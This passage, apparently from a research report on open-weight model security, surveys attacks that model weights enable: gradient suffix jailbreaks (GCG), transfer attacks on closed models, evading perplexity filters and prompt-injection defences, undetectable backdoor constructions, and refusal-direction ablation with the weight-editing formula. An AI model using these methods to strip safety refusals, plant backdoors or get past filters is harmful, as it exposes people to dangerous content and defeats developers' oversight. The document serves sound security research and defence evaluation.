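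A substitute dataset therefore shows that some available data would produce similar behaviour. It doesn't show which examples the developer used, because many different datasets can move the weights in nearly the same direction. Part of the similarity comes from the labels, which the final model supplied. Randomly chosen passages with those labels were enough for 65.6% accuracy on news topics. For safety training, the final model would likewise supply the refusals, so the resulting dataset might teach another model to refuse similar requests. The attacker would still not know which requests the developer had included and which it had overlooked.

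*WARP* (Huang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) estimates the proportions of different kinds of training data, which is an easier task. Its method also compares the weights before and after fine-tuning, and measures how strongly examples of each kind would push the model along the path between them. The estimated shares were off by an average of 0.104 for GPT-2 and 0.046 for BERT, another small language model. Guessing that all kinds were equally common gave an average error of 0.154. The method needs a list of the kinds of data and examples of each. Someone who suspected that a developer had trained refusals about weapons, fraud and self-harm might be able to estimate the balance between them, but would not discover a fourth subject missing from the list.

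### Comparing the base model with the final model

A published base model isn't quite θ₀, because it usually predates instruction training as well as safety training. The difference between its weights and the final model's therefore reflects everything the developer did after pretraining, not just refusal training.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, tested such comparisons on 33 models that researchers had fine-tuned for narrow purposes, such as believing false facts about baking or giving risky financial advice. They ran each model, before and after fine-tuning, on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and averaged the differences in activations at the first few tokens. They translated the averages into words, which included "culinary" and "masterful" for one baking model. They also added the averages to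 the model's activations to see how its writing changed. An AI agent that had these results and could question the models five times identified the broad purpose of 91% of them. Without the results, it identified 39%, even with 50 questions.

Ordinary safety training is much harder to read this way. Minder and colleagues found that broad fine-tuning, of the kind that turns a base model into a chat model, left little or no detectable trace. Even for narrowly fine-tuned models, mixing in an equal amount of ordinary pretraining text made the agent fail. Developers normally teach refusals alongside many other skills, which has a similar effect.

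Comparing a base model with its chat version can still reveal features related to refusal if the comparison includes harmful requests. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) compares the two using a crosscoder, a tool that describes both models' activations with a shared dictionary of features. Some of the features specific to the chat model respond to requests for harmful instructions, and another responds when the model has refused. An average over random web text would probably miss these features, because most web text contains nothing for a model to refuse. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, adapted the tool to prioritise directions that differ between the models. In 10 narrowly fine-tuned models, they isolated features that caused the new behaviour.

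Some apparent differences between models come from the tool used to compare them. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) describes an artificial example in which the factors that two models shared were known in advance. A statistical gap between shared and exclusive features appeared when the dictionary had 1,024 entries for 700 factors, and vanished when it had 4,096 entries for 450. An analyst who saw only the first result might have attributed the gap to fine-tuning.

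Internal access may also add little if the goal is only to describe how two models' behaviour differs. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) found in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* that having a language model describe the differences worked about as well as a method based on internal features. White-box comparison is more useful for finding where in the model a behaviour comes from, which matters to someone who wants to remove it.

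### Inferring the developer's aims

Researchers have used "auditing games" to test how well outsiders can work out a trainer's hidden objectives. In one, the trainers gave a model 52 biases, all based on false claims about what AI reward models prefer, and trained it to conceal them. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) note in *Diff Mining* that some teams of auditors failed to uncover the objectives even after tens of hours of work.

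Kocher and colleagues compared the original and fine-tuned models in an open copy of the game. They ran both models on the same ordinary text and compared their logits, the scores a model gives every possible next token before turning them into probabilities. At each position, they found the 100 tokens whose logits rose most after fine-tuning, then counted which tokens appeared most often. The resulting list contained words related to at least a third of the biases, including "chocolate", from a bias about recipes. Several versions of "AI" near the top pointed to the theme that the biases shared. The method needs only the logits, so a provider could allow it without releasing the weights.

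Finding the word "chocolate" in an analysis of the weights doesn't show whether the trainers wanted more or less of it in recipes. Safety training raises the same problem on a larger scale. A cluster of medical words could mean that a developer feared dangerous advice, had a legal worry, or used many medical examples to teach general helpfulness. Two developers with different priorities could even arrive at the same weights, and then no analysis of those weights could tell their aims apart.

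### Backdoors that nobody can detect efficiently

A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets someone with a secret key change a model's output by altering the input slightly. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for judging loan applications. The company could later sell customers small changes to their applications that guarantee approval. The researchers asked whether the bank could discover the backdoor by inspecting the model.

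They call a backdoor white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish backdoored models from honestly trained ones, even when it has every weight. "Efficient" means that the running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The main example is a classifier with one hidden layer, which computes:

h(x) = sign of [sum over i of wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ · x + bᵢ))]

An honest trainer draws the vectors gᵢ from a normal distribution and uses the training data only to set the output weights wᵢ. A dishonest trainer draws the gᵢ from a different distribution, designed so that adding a secret vector k to any input x changes every gᵢ · x by about a half plus some whole number. That shifts each cosine by half a cycle and reverses its sign, so the whole sum changes sign and the classifier gives the opposite answer.

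Telling the two distributions apart would require solving a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors. An efficient solution would also give an efficient way to find approximately short vectors in any high-dimensional lattice, which is a regular grid of points. Some cryptography designed to resist quantum computers relies on this task being hard. The guarantee is conditional because nobody has proved that these lattice problems are hard.

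Goldwasser and colleagues give a similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs. The inspector would have to solve sparse PCA, which means detecting extra variation along a hidden direction with few non-zero entries. This is assumed to be hard based on the planted clique conjecture, that no efficient algorithm can reliably find a moderately large group of fully connected points hidden in a random graph.

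Both constructions remain undetectable even if the inspector also has the training data, because the dishonest trainer follows the normal procedure and tampers only with the random numbers. Publishing the data and code would not expose the backdoor, so the paper suggests that the customer could supply the random numbers and require a cryptographic proof that the trainer used them correctly.

A separate construction can use digital signatures to add a backdoor to any classifier. Digital signatures exist if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. This backdoor is guaranteed to be undetectable only to inspectors with black-box access. Someone who reads the weights might notice the part of the network that checks signatures, but they still could not find an input that triggers the backdoor.

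The white-box results don't directly cover language models, because they depend on a random first layer that training leaves alone, and developers normally train every layer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea using obfuscation, which scrambles a program while preserving what it does. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, point out that this method is far too inefficient for practical use, and that even the honest models in the comparison must contain scrambled programs. Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, came closer to everyday practice with pretrained image classifiers. Their backdoor succeeded on more than 93% of triggered images in a standard dataset, and three existing detectors did little better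 than chance. Their proof assumes that sparse PCA is hard, and compares the backdoored model with a copy of the clean one with random noise added.

Bogdanov and colleagues also have a stronger result for some deep networks. It applies when the first layer is a fixed random matrix that compresses the input, the later layers neither shrink nor stretch differences too much, and the inputs are whole numbers in a limited range. Anyone with the trainer's key can then change any input substantially while leaving the output almost the same. The backdoored and honest models are so similar statistically that even an inspector with unlimited computing power has only a small advantage in telling them apart. An exhaustive search could find very different inputs that produce almost the same output, but honest models have such inputs too, and the weights don't show whether the trainer knows how to find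 them.

These examples show that having information is different from being able to use it. In game theory, a follower who observes θ can base its reply on any property of θ, however long that property would take to compute. Someone who downloads Goldwasser and colleagues' classifier has every weight but may still be unable to tell whether it contains a backdoor. OBSERVATION holds in that case, even though the downloader does not understand everything the weights do. Developers exploit the same gap between having and using information when they plant decoys in the weights to mislead attackers.

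### Whether an attacker needs the process

The training process affects an attack on a downloaded model only through the final weights θ. If two developers reach the same θ in different ways, any given attack has the same effect on both models. An attacker with unlimited computing power would therefore gain nothing from the training data or test records, because they could compute the best response b(θ) from θ alone. They would not need to know the developer's aims either, since a follower who has seen the leader's move does not need the leader's payoffs.

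Real attackers have limited time, and knowledge of the training process can shorten their search. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 possible attacks works. Trying them in random order takes about 500 attempts on average. If leaked test records rule out 900 of the attacks, the average falls to about 50. This saves a lot of time if each attempt takes an expert a day, but little if a computer can make all 1,000 overnight. Having the model also often makes the records unnecessary. An attacker who wonders whether the refusal data covered Swahili can ask the model harmful questions in Swahili and check whether it refuses.

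Knowing how a model was trained is more useful to attackers who can't judge its answers. A novice may get the model to describe a dangerous procedure but be unable to tell whether the description is correct. If the novice knew that the developer had removed the relevant scientific texts before pretraining, they would have a reason to distrust the answer. They would not learn this by testing whether the model refuses.

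A secret backdoor key is the extreme case of an advantage the trainer can keep after releasing the weights. Bogdanov and colleagues report that the key to the lattice-based backdoor in Goldwasser and colleagues' paper gives its holder no special power, because outsiders can do better than the backdoor without the key. In Bogdanov and colleagues' own construction, no efficient attacker without the key can match what it allows, if the cryptographic assumptions hold. The trainer, or anyone the trainer tells, then has an attack that other downloaders cannot find in practice. Those downloaders can still use every attack that doesn't need the key, which may be enough for a person who only wants answers to refused questions.

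## Gradient-based suffix search

Someone who has downloaded a model can calculate which wording will make it comply. *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduced the best-known method, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG). GCG leaves the refused request unchanged and searches for a suffix, a string of tokens to add after it. The suffix often looks like gibberish. Before GCG, people wrote most successful jailbreaks by hand, and attempts to automate the work had been unreliable.

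### What the search takes from the weights

GCG uses the model's weights θ to calculate the probability of a given reply and the gradient of that probability with respect to the input. The attacker doesn't need the base model, the training data or any theory of how the model refuses.

The attacker begins by choosing a target, which is an opening for the reply that agrees to the request. A model that has started by agreeing will often continue with the answer, especially if safety training mostly changed the probabilities of the first few tokens. Let q be the request, s the suffix and y the target, made up of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on. The loss is:

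L(s) = −log p(y | q, s) = −[log p(y₁ | q, s) + log p(y₂ | q, s, y₁) + …]

Suppose the target has two tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5 and 0.2. The probability of the whole target is 0.1 and the loss, using natural logarithms, is 2.3. A suffix that raised both probabilities to 0.9 would reduce the loss to 0.21.

Minimising this loss is hard because tokens are discrete. Someone attacking an image classifier can make a pixel slightly darker and follow the gradient, but there is no such thing as a slightly different token. GCG gets around this by writing each suffix token as a list of numbers, one for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token in use and 0 for all the others. The model's calculations still work if these numbers are fractions, so the loss has a gradient with respect to them. If g is the gradient at one position in the suffix, replacing token a with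 token b should change the loss by roughly:

g(b) − g(a)

A single gradient calculation gives this estimate for every possible swap at every position.

The estimate can be badly wrong because a swap is a large change, and the gradient is reliable only for tiny ones. Suppose that moving a fraction t of the way from the old token to the new one changes the loss by −t + 3t². The slope at t = 0 is −1, so the gradient predicts that the full swap will lower the loss by 1, but it actually raises the loss by 2. GCG therefore uses gradients only to shortlist swaps. It then runs the model on a random sample of the shortlist, keeps the swap with the lowest loss, and repeats.

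Zou and colleagues compared GCG with AutoPrompt, an earlier method that picks one position in advance and considers only swaps there. On 100 harmful requests to a small Llama 2 chat model, GCG succeeded 56% of the time and AutoPrompt 45%. Two methods that replace tokens with continuous approximations never succeeded. All four methods had gradients, so how an attacker uses them matters. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026) tested suffixes of random tokens, with no search, and confirmed that random tokens don't account for the attack's success.

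### The closest case to the standard game

Suffix search fits the leader-follower game well. The developer's θ stays fixed, and the attacker's set of replies A contains only texts, so the MOVES premise holds. If the attacker's payoff U(θ, s) is −L(s), the best response is the suffix with the lowest loss, and GCG searches for it. Gao and colleagues' game has the same form, except that a suffix can be any text.

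Changing the weights affects only the attacker's own copy, but a suffix is ordinary text, so one found in private may work on any service that runs the same model. Zou and colleagues also searched for "universal" suffixes by adding up the losses for 25 requests. On Llama 2, one such suffix worked for 88% of those requests and 84% of 100 new ones. One person with the necessary hardware could therefore run the search and share the suffix with people who don't have that hardware.

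But such a service may filter what its users send. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, tested a filter that rejects text containing very unusual pairs of neighbouring tokens. Set to accept 99.9% of ordinary text, the filter stopped GCG's usual suffixes. They then restricted the search to swaps that would pass the filter. Average success across ten models was 24%, compared with 28% for ordinary GCG with no filter.

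### Why a failed search proves little

The RESPONSE premise requires the attacker to find the best reply, and suffix search can't guarantee that. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, there are about 10^45 possible suffixes of ten tokens. Checking them all at a billion per second would take more than 10^28 years. *Exploring Jailbreak Vulnerability Across Depth-Based Dynamic Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes direct optimisation over tokens as intractable.

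GCG changes one token at a time, so it can get stuck at a suffix that no single swap improves, even if changing two tokens together would help. The suffix it finds depends partly on the one it starts from. *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) tries to reduce this problem by running several short searches and choosing which of their suffixes to continue from. Other researchers have changed the target, the starting suffix or the position of the added tokens.

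The suffix with the lowest loss might not be the most harmful. The loss measures how likely the model is to begin with the target, but the model can produce that opening and then refuse. In *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026) tested a basic search that optimises only the probability of the target, and it succeeded on 42% of requests to Llama 2. Their full version used a stricter loss, kept candidates from throughout the search, including some with higher losses, and used a classifier to find those that drew harmful answers from the model. Success rose to 78% with one final prompt per request, although selecting candidates this way gives the attacker many extra tries.

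A suffix can also work on instructions that its loss did not cover. *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers* (2025) tested over 1,000 GCG suffixes for a small Gemma 2 model on 741 harmful instructions. Each suffix had been optimised for a single instruction, but most worked on at least 2% of the instructions tested, and some were much stronger than others.

If GCG finds a suffix s, the attacker knows that the best response is at least as good:

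U(θ, s) ≤ U(θ, b(θ))

A failed search does not show that no successful suffix exists. In Zou and colleagues' tests on Llama 2, searching separately for each request succeeded 56% of the time, but one universal suffix worked on 84% of new requests. The two tests used different requests, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that many of the separate searches failed even though a successful suffix existed.

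*Auditing Prompt Injection Defenses Before They Reach Users* (Yang, Stevanoski and colleagues, 2025) gives a clearer example. It studies SecAlign, which trains models to ignore prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in material the model has to process, such as an email. Standard GCG succeeded 6% of the time on a Llama 3 model with this training, and giving it more steps helped only slightly.

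They then used the weights from before and after SecAlign training to create a series of models in between. If θ₀ is the undefended model and θ the defended one, each intermediate model has weights:

θ₀ + λ(θ − θ₀), with λ between 0 and 1

They first searched for a suffix against a weakly defended model, then used the result to start the search against the next model in a series that ended with the fully defended one. This produced working suffixes for 90% of 20 test prompts on the fully defended model. Standard GCG had a low success rate against the same weights, so that rate reflected the difficulty of the search. An attack counted as successful if the model printed a harmless word, so the result is weak evidence about refusals of dangerous requests. It does show that a published earlier version of a model can help an attacker find an input that works on the final one.

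### Gradients against other methods

Recent comparisons don't show GCG beating gradient-free methods, as we would expect if gradients gave attackers a decisive advantage. The table gives attack success rates reported by Muhamed and colleagues and by Boreiko and colleagues for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model without added safety training.

| Attack | How it works | Muhamed and colleagues | Boreiko and colleagues |
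|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Searches for a suffix using gradients | 27.7% | 9% |
| PAIR | Another language model rewrites the request after seeing each answer | 55.1% | 2% |
| AutoDAN | Evolves prompts from human-written ones | 0.4% | 4% |
| Human jailbreaks | Uses existing prompts written by people | 2.9% | not tested |
| Random search | Tries random swaps in a suffix inside a handwritten template | not tested | 95% |

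PAIR only requires sending prompts and reading answers, yet it succeeded twice as often as GCG in Muhamed and colleagues' tests. It did worse than GCG in tests by Boreiko and colleagues, who gave the model a system prompt telling it to be safe. That prompt may explain part of the difference, and the two groups also judged answers differently. Nurlanov and colleagues list another figure for PAIR on this model, 24.4%. These results can't establish which attack is better. But GCG wasn't the most successful method in either column, and the random search that reached 95% used the model's output probabilities but no gradients.

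Testing only with GCG can also make a defence look much stronger than it is. Muhamed and colleagues tested six versions of Llama 3 with additional safety training. For four of them, GCG's success rate was 8% or lower, but PAIR's was between 32% and 40%.

Nurlanov and colleagues tested more directly whether gradients help. They compared GCG with their own basic search, which makes random swaps and checks the output scores, giving both the same amount of computation and suffix length. Gradients made no clear difference, with GCG succeeding on 45% (±5 percentage points) of requests to Llama 2 and random search on 42% (±4). Each search took hundreds of thousands of evaluations, though, so for this kind of attack the main advantage of having the weights may be unlimited private trials. Gradient search can also be slow. *Jailbreaking Open-Weight LLMs via Random Embedding Perturbations* (2026) found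 that an improved version of GCG used the most GPU hours of the attacks it compared.

The most extensive test of attacks on published defences is from Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*. They attacked 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections, most of which had originally reported attack success rates near zero. They adapted their attacks to each defence and achieved success rates above 90% against most of them. They used four kinds of attack:

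- Gradient attacks, using GCG.
- Reinforcement learning, which trains a language model to write better attacks by rewarding its successful attempts.
- Search, in which a language model repeatedly modifies the most promising attacks so far.
- Human attackers, more than 500 of whom took part in a competition with prizes.

The researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work on each defence, so the results don't rank the four kinds of attack. They used gradients against only one defence, an optimised prompt called RPO, where GCG succeeded 96% of the time and reinforcement learning 98%. In general, they called gradient attacks "still unreliable" and recommended methods that work directly with text. Against RPO, however, their reinforcement-learning attack used both the model's answers and the probability it gave to a target reply, which someone who has downloaded the model can always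 calculate but an API may not reveal.

Search succeeded in 69% of 29 prompt-injection scenarios, while at least one human attacker succeeded in each of them. This comparison favours the humans, because many people tried each scenario and the search ran only once. Three participants tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

Knowing how a defence worked helped the attacker even without access to its weights. One defence, MELON, runs an AI agent a second time with a different task and checks whether it takes the same actions. The search attack succeeded against MELON 76% of the time with no information about the defence. Given a full description, the search found attacks that behaved differently in the two runs, and success rose to 95%. An attacker could get the same information from the published MELON paper.

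*Claudini* (2026) suggests that some of the weakness of gradient attacks came from the algorithms. In the study, AI agents were given a library of more than 30 existing attack methods, and they wrote and tested new ones. The first target was gpt-oss-safeguard-20b, an open-weight OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. On 40 requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, the best existing method got the model to label 47.5% as safe. The best new method, written by Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 80% with the same computing budget. When a classifier like this filters requests to another model, an attacker has to get past it, but the other model may still refuse to answer.

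The agents also developed methods on three unrelated models by trying to make them output random tokens. The researchers then used these methods for prompt injection against a 70-billion-parameter model with SecAlign training. The best methods succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best existing method had an 82% success rate after automatic tuning. Most of the improvement came from combining and adjusting known techniques. The new attacks had the same access to the weights as the earlier ones, so a developer who tests a model with today's best search may underestimate what attackers will be able to do with the model next year.

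### Attacking a closed model through an open one

GCG can't run directly on a closed model because the attacker can't calculate the model's gradients. The attacker can instead find a suffix on an open model, called a surrogate, and try it on the closed one. This is called a transfer attack.

Zou and colleagues optimised suffixes on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of open models, then tested them by adding them to 388 harmful requests sent to the closed models of the time. The table shows how often the closed models complied when given the request alone, when one suffix was added, and when several suffixes were tried and at least one worked.

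| Closed model | Request alone | One suffix | Any of several suffixes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 47.4% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 29.1% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0.0% | 37.6% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0.0% | 1.8% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 | 0.0% | 36.1% | 66.0% |

These models date from 2023, so the figures are weak evidence of how easily current ones can be attacked. For PaLM 2, an attack also counted as successful if any of eight answers complied. Still, some suffixes worked on models whose weights the attacker had never seen, although success varied greatly between models. Zou and colleagues suggest that the attack worked especially well on the GPT models because Vicuna had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

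In the leader-follower game, seeing every weight of a surrogate gives the attacker only partial information about the closed model. That information is more useful when the two models are closely related. Yang and colleagues found a suffix on a SecAlign-trained Llama 3 model and tried it on Meta's defended version of Llama 3.1, without using that model's weights. It worked 63.9% of the time. Suffixes from defended Mistral and Qwen models never worked. The two Llama models had similar defences as well as similar origins, so the experiment doesn't show which similarity mattered more.

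An attack can also become too specialised for the surrogate to work well on a closed model. When Zou and colleagues followed one search over time, the suffix's success on closed models rose at first, then fell as the search continued to optimise it for the open models. Nurlanov and colleagues saw a similar trade-off with length, where longer suffixes worked better on the open model but transferred less well.

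Using several surrogates can help, because a suffix that works on all of them is less likely to depend on one model's peculiarities. Gradient methods have trouble combining models with different tokenizers, since each model's gradients refer to its own vocabulary. Nurlanov and colleagues' random search avoids this by testing the same text on each model. Its attacks transferred to GPT-3.5 Turbo 82.9% of the time and to Gemini 1.5 Pro 51.2% of the time, compared with 53.5% and 12.5% for GCG. The difference was small on GPT-4 Turbo, at 22.0% against 19.5%. The random search tried up to 20 prompts per request, so its figures are not single-try rates.

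The attacker can learn more by testing the suffix on the closed model, but the provider can see those attempts and block the suffix, add a filter or retrain the model. A developer that publishes one model and keeps a closely related one behind an API should consider the risk to both, since the open model may help attackers prepare attacks on the closed one.

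## Refusal-direction ablation and activation attacks

Suffix search looks for text that gets past the model's refusals without changing the model. Someone who runs the model can also change its internal computation, which often takes much less searching. The best-known method removes a single component from the model's activations.

### A direction for refusal

As a model processes text, each token has a running vector, called the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, recorded these vectors while chat models read harmful and harmless requests. They averaged the vectors for each group and subtracted one average from the other:

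r = mean activation on harmful requests − mean activation on harmless requests

Two groups of texts differ in many ways, so the difference between their average activations may have nothing to do with refusal. The researchers therefore tested whether changing the activations along r changed the models' behavior. The models answered harmful requests they had previously refused when the component along r was removed, and refused harmless requests when r was added. For example, one Gemma model declined to list the health benefits of yoga, saying that yoga could be dangerous.

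"Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction" reports tests on 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Yi, Gemma, Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. The main test was JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests. One measure searched the answers for stock refusal phrases such as "I'm sorry", and a separate classifier judged whether the content was unsafe. The unmodified models refused nearly all the requests. Removing the refusal direction lowered the refusal rates and produced unsafe answers.

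### Removing the direction

To remove the direction, first rescale r to length 1. The dot product r·x then measures how much of an activation x lies along r, and ablation subtracts exactly that much:

x' = x − r(r·x)

Suppose r = (0.6, 0.8) and x = (2, 1). Then r·x = 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, and subtracting 2r = (1.2, 1.6) from x leaves x' = (0.8, −0.6). The result has no component along r, because r·x' = 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. Real activations have thousands of entries, and Arditi and colleagues applied the formula at every layer and every token.

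Editing the weights has the same effect. If a matrix W receives a vector h, it adds Wh to the residual stream. Ablating that output gives:

Wh − r(r·Wh) = W'h, where W' = W − rrᵀW

This applies the ablation formula to each column of W. If the columns are (2, 1) and (1, 0), they become (0.8, −0.6) and (0.64, −0.48). Both new columns are perpendicular to r, so the edited matrix's output has no component along r for any input. If every matrix and bias that writes to the residual stream is edited the same way, the stream never acquires a component along r.

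Editing activations requires software that intervenes every time the model runs, whereas weights need to be edited only once, and anyone can then run the edited file with ordinary software. Users call the weight edit "abliteration", and it produced many of the public models with refusals removed. Both methods are tampering, which the MOVES premise excludes.

Ablation also makes it much easier for the attacker to find a good response to the safety training. Arditi and colleagues needed no gradients or examples of harmful answers, and they put the cost of modifying a 70-billion-parameter model at under $5. The same edit applies to every request. It may not be the attacker's best response, but finding it doesn't require searching a vast number of possible suffixes.

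### Success rates and side effects

The researchers also tested the weight edit on 159 requests from another benchmark, HarmBench. The table shows attack success rates with and without each model's default system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a user's message. The GCG results use the default prompt.

| Model | Ablation, default prompt | Ablation, no system prompt | GCG, default prompt |
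|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.6% | 79.9% | 34.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 6.9% | 61.0% | 28.0% |
| Llama 2 70B | 4.4% | 62.9% | 36.0% |
| Qwen 7B | 79.2% | 74.8% | 79.5% |
| Qwen 14B | 84.3% | 74.8% | 83.5% |
| Qwen 72B | 78.0% | 79.2% | not tested |

The system prompt protected the Llama 2 models considerably, but someone with the weights can leave it out, so the rates without it are more relevant to open release. Those rates aren't comparable with the GCG rates, because GCG might also have done better without the prompt.

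The edit did little damage to general ability. For the largest model in each family, scores on exam questions, science questions and school mathematics changed by at most 1.5 percentage points. Scores on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods, fell by 1.0 to 3.5 points. Arditi and colleagues note that this test covers stereotypes and conspiracy theories, subjects close to those that models refuse to discuss.

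Benchmark scores can miss other changes. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (Fafuła, 2026) compared original and abliterated versions of a Gemma 4 and a Qwen3 model on a decision task where the original models made all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing. Abliteration still made Gemma less confident and Qwen more confident. The refusal direction therefore seems to affect more than refusal, though these results come from two models that the same person had abliterated.

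### Steering vectors and continuous inputs

Ablation belongs to a wider group of attacks on activations. *Steering* adds a fixed vector v, multiplied by a chosen strength α:

x' = x + αv

Subtracting the refusal direction can suppress refusals too, but it removes the same amount from every activation. If v = r and α = −2, the activation (2, 1) becomes (0.8, −0.6), as it would under ablation. The activation (1, 0) has a component of only 0.6 along r, so subtracting 2r leaves it with −1.4, whereas ablation would leave it with zero. Steering can also change other traits, for instance by adding a vector that makes the model talk like a villain.

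*Embedding attacks* change the vectors that enter the first layer. A model normally looks up a fixed vector, or embedding, for each token, but someone running the model can skip the lookup and supply any vector. Unlike tokens, vectors can change by small amounts, so the attacker can follow the gradient directly.

In *Soft Prompt Threats*, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2024) optimised such vectors to make four open models begin their answers by agreeing, while the weights stayed fixed. When they optimised separately for each request and counted success at any point in the search, the attack worked on at least 99.4% of requests. GCG had succeeded on 56% on Llama 2, but the comparison is uneven because the vector attack was allowed repeated attempts. Some of the vectors also worked on requests they had not been optimised for, as universal suffixes do. The researchers report that the attack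 was orders of magnitude faster than earlier ones and took less computation than fine-tuning the refusals away, with an equal or higher success rate.

An attacker can also optimise a change to the hidden states at a later layer, using the same loss as in suffix search. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (2025) argues that testing an open-weight model with inputs alone cannot measure its risks, and adds tests that tamper with activations and weights. *TamperBench* (2026), a test suite for safeguards, also covers both kinds of tampering.

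### Internal states that no text can produce

Users of a hosted model can type in a suffix, but the other attacks can put a model into states that no prompt produces.

In an embedding attack, the optimised vector will almost never match a real token's vector, because a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens gives the first layer only 32,000 possible vectors at each position. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves a similar result for steering. There are finitely many prompts of limited length, so they produce only finitely many activations in a continuous space, and adding a steering vector to one of these activations will almost surely not produce another. The proof covers vectors computed as differences of means, like r. An attacker could choose a vector that makes one activation match that of another prompt, but the next token's activations would almost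 surely differ.

They also tried to work backwards from activations to prompts in three small models. Their search algorithm recovered ordinary prompts from unsteered activations, but it failed at the first token every time when given steered ones. The unsteered activations closest to the steered ones usually belonged to the original prompt, which the unsteered model still refused.

The proof treats activations as exact real numbers, whereas computers round them. It also doesn't rule out a prompt whose activations come very close to the steered ones, though the experiments found none. Finally, the proof covers only adding a vector. A prompt that exactly reproduces ablation seems just as unlikely, because it would have to make the component along r zero at every layer and token.

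A prompt can still produce similar behaviour. Arditi and colleagues found that one adversarial suffix made a small Qwen model's activations along the refusal direction r resemble those for harmless requests. Mishra and colleagues used prompts containing examples of harmful questions and answers to stop a model from refusing. Adding more examples made the attack work better but moved the activations further from those produced by steering, so prompting and steering probably work differently.

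The distinction matters when a developer tests a safeguard. Mishra and colleagues compared steering to a simple attack that makes the reply begin with "Here", and counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success.

| Model | No attack | "Here" attack | Steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 3.8% | 92.8% | 99.0% |
| Same model with latent adversarial training | 0% | 0% | 91.0% |

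Latent adversarial training perturbs a model's hidden states during training. It stopped the "Here" attack completely but had little effect on steering. A developer who tested only the "Here" attack would think a model trained this way was very safe, which might be reasonable for an API but not for an open release. It would also be a mistake to treat successful steering as evidence that users of a hosted model can get the same answers through prompts.

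### How many directions?

Arditi and colleagues described their result as an existence proof and left open what the direction represents. Other researchers have since questioned whether removing the direction is the right operation and whether there is only one such direction.

Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, object that ablation treats zero as the natural level of refusal. Activations for harmless requests may have a substantial component along r, and setting it to zero could then put the model in a state it never normally reaches. Their method moves the component to its average value on harmless requests. If m is the mean harmless activation:

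x' = x − r(r·x) + r(r·m)

In the earlier example, if the harmless average is 0.5 along r, then x' is (1.1, −0.2) instead of (0.8, −0.6). An affine function is a linear function plus a constant, and the constant here is r(r·m). In Hermes Eagle RWKV, a recurrent language model, plain ablation produced nonsense, while the corrected method produced coherent answers. The two methods give nearly the same result when r·m is close to zero, which may be why plain ablation works on so many other models.

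Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, found that r isn't the only direction that works. They used gradients to search for directions that suppress refusal when removed, induce it when added, and leave harmless answers alone. They then looked for whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination of some basis vectors with non-negative weights:

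λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λₙbₙ, with every λ at least 0 and not all of them 0

If b₁ = (1, 0) and b₂ = (0, 1), the cone contains (0.6, 0.8) and every other direction between the two. The researchers found refusal cones with up to five dimensions in Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 models. The worst directions were less effective in cones with more dimensions, especially in smaller models.

Several perpendicular directions could still control the same mechanism, because removing one in an early layer can change another in a later layer. Wollschläger and colleagues therefore searched for directions that hardly affected each other at any layer, and found several. In a small Gemma model, removing four or more of these together suppressed refusal better than removing the difference-in-means direction. They also used GCG to find suffixes that reduced activation along one of the new directions. These suffixes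 succeeded 36% of the time, which shows that text can manipulate the direction without tampering with the model.

The gradient-based directions also had smaller side effects. Ablating the difference-in-means direction in a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model lowered its TruthfulQA score from 61.1 to 52.8, while ablating the gradient-based direction lowered it only to 56.7. The side effects of an early version of an attack therefore may not predict those of a better version.

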